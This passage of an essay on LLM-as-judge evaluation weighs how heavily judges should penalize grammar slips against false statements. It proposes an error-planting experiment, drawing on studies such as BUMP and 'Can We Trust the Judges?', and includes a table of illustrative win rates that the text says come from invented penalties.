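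There is a good case that judges should not penalize bad grammar heavily. Most readers can tell what a writer meant despite a misspelling, but a reader who doesn't know the subject can't correct a false statement or even notice it. A judge is most useful when it catches what the reader would miss. Software can also easily correct spelling and grammar afterwards without changing the claims. And when judges grade human writing, one that is strict about grammar would mark down people who know their subject but write in a second language.

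Fluent models rarely make grammar mistakes. Hosking and colleagues found fluency errors in only about 1% of the texts they studied in 2023, and false statements in many more. When a judge ranks leading chatbots in English, its leniency about facts can therefore affect the result much more often than its severity about grammar. That severity could still affect the ranking of weaker models, or of answers in languages that models write less well.

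However, an answer has no value if nobody can understand it. GPT-4's advice about "differing emotions" may have had a sound idea behind it, but it gives the reader nothing to act on. In a recipe or instructions for taking medicine, a missing "not" is both a grammar mistake and a dangerous falsehood. Bad English can also be a fair warning sign, because a reader who knows nothing else about a text may reasonably suspect that someone who didn't proofread it didn't check the facts either. And for some tasks, such as writing a cover letter or a model answer for language students, good English is what the user asked for.

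Both arguments support penalizing a language error in proportion to the meaning it destroys. By that standard, "Whenevr" should receive almost no penalty, and a sentence that nobody can interpret should be penalized as heavily as leaving the advice out. Researchers could measure the damage directly by giving some people the sound answer and others a flawed version, then testing what they understood and what they would do. If readers are as well informed by an answer with 15 slips as by the sound one, a judge that penalizes those slips as heavily as three false statements is wrong for that task. None of the studies covered here has done this test.

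### A better experiment

A test could measure the exchange rate by starting from one sound answer per question and adding errors through minimal edits. It could, for example, combine 0, 1, 5 or 15 grammar slips with 0, 1 or 3 false statements. That makes 12 versions of each answer, as many as Wu and Aji used, so comparing all pairs in both orders for 40 questions would again take 5,280 verdicts. The table shows how often each version would beat the sound answer if the judge applied the invented penalties of 0.8 and 0.2.

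| | No slips | 1 slip | 5 slips | 15 slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false statements | – | 45% | 27% | 5% |
| 1 false statement | 31% | 27% | 14% | 2% |
| 3 false statements | 8% | 7% | 3% | 0.4% |

Badly flawed versions almost never beat the sound answer, so comparing them with it does little to show which of them the judge penalizes more. The most informative comparisons are between flawed versions with similar total penalties, such as one with a single false statement and one with five grammar errors. A researcher can use these results to estimate f and g, and can test whether the two kinds of error interact by adding a term for answers that contain both.

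Adding questions would help more than collecting more verdicts on the same answers. Suppose each question gives one independent verdict on a pair of versions. The experiment would then need about 115 questions, nearly three times as many as in 2023, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true preference of 63% from an even split at the usual 5% significance level.

Ma and colleagues showed that people can plant factual errors one at a time. For 100 articles, they asked workers for one error of each of seven types, such as a wrong person or a wrong time. The researchers checked every edit by hand and found that 16% didn't match the type requested. For example, one worker who was asked for a wrong circumstance changed the value of a drug haul from $105 million to $250 million, which the researchers classed as another type. For a second set of 100 articles, the workers could choose any error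 they liked, and some of these errors were subtler. One worker who was asked for a particular type of error changed a "communal elevator shaft" to a "communal staircase", and 9 of the 12 programs scored the altered summary lower. Another worker, who was free to choose, wrote "private elevator shaft", and only 4 programs scored that summary lower. Since two errors of the same type can differ a good deal in how hard they are to detect, an experiment should measure that difficulty.

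The same study warns against relying on pairwise results alone. BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, gave the altered summary a lower score in 92% of the pairs in the first set. But its ROC AUC on that set was only 60%, because its scores for faithful and unfaithful summaries of different articles overlapped heavily. A judge could likewise pick the true answer whenever it sees both versions, yet miss the error when it sees only the false one.

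BUMP has only one error per summary and no deliberate language errors. *Can We Trust the Judges?* offers a method for planting more errors in an answer. A language model ranks the answer's facts by importance, leaving out those that the question already reveals. The program then divides about the top 80% into four groups, each with a mix of major and minor facts, and falsifies one group after another. This spreads the damage fairly evenly, although the researchers concede that a change may matter less in a wordy answer than in a short one.

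Machine-made errors are much cheaper than human ones. In the same paper's blind comparison of 80 altered answers, both evaluators preferred the program's version in 6 cases and the expert's in 3. The researchers decided in advance that the program would pass if its average score, on a scale from −1 (expert better) to +1 (program better), was reliably above −0.1. They report an average of 0.125, which is hard to reconcile with their table of verdicts. Counting only unanimous preferences gives (6 − 3) / 80, or about 0.04. By a rough calculation, the lower limit is about −0.02, so the program still passes. But the evaluators agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.113), so many of the ties may mean that they couldn't tell good planted errors from bad ones.

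In a better experiment, the harmless edits would change as many words as the harmful ones. If 15 errors alter 15 words, the control would replace 15 words with synonyms, and any penalty for it would show how much the judge reacts to change itself. For harmless edits, Doddapaneni and colleagues used paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro and attempted flaws that their reviewers considered too slight to penalize. *Can We Trust the Judges?* had no such control and names it as the natural next step. In a test of tone, the control would be a neutral rewrite by the same model, with a check that both versions keep every piece of advice.

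The experiment would also need judges from several companies, including current ones, and more than one wording of the instructions. Some versions would state how much accuracy and language should count, and others would leave it open. If the exchange rate between accuracy and language changes with the instructions, the user can correct a badly weighted judge by stating the intended weights in the instructions. If it does not change, the user would have to grade accuracy separately and do the weighting outside the model.
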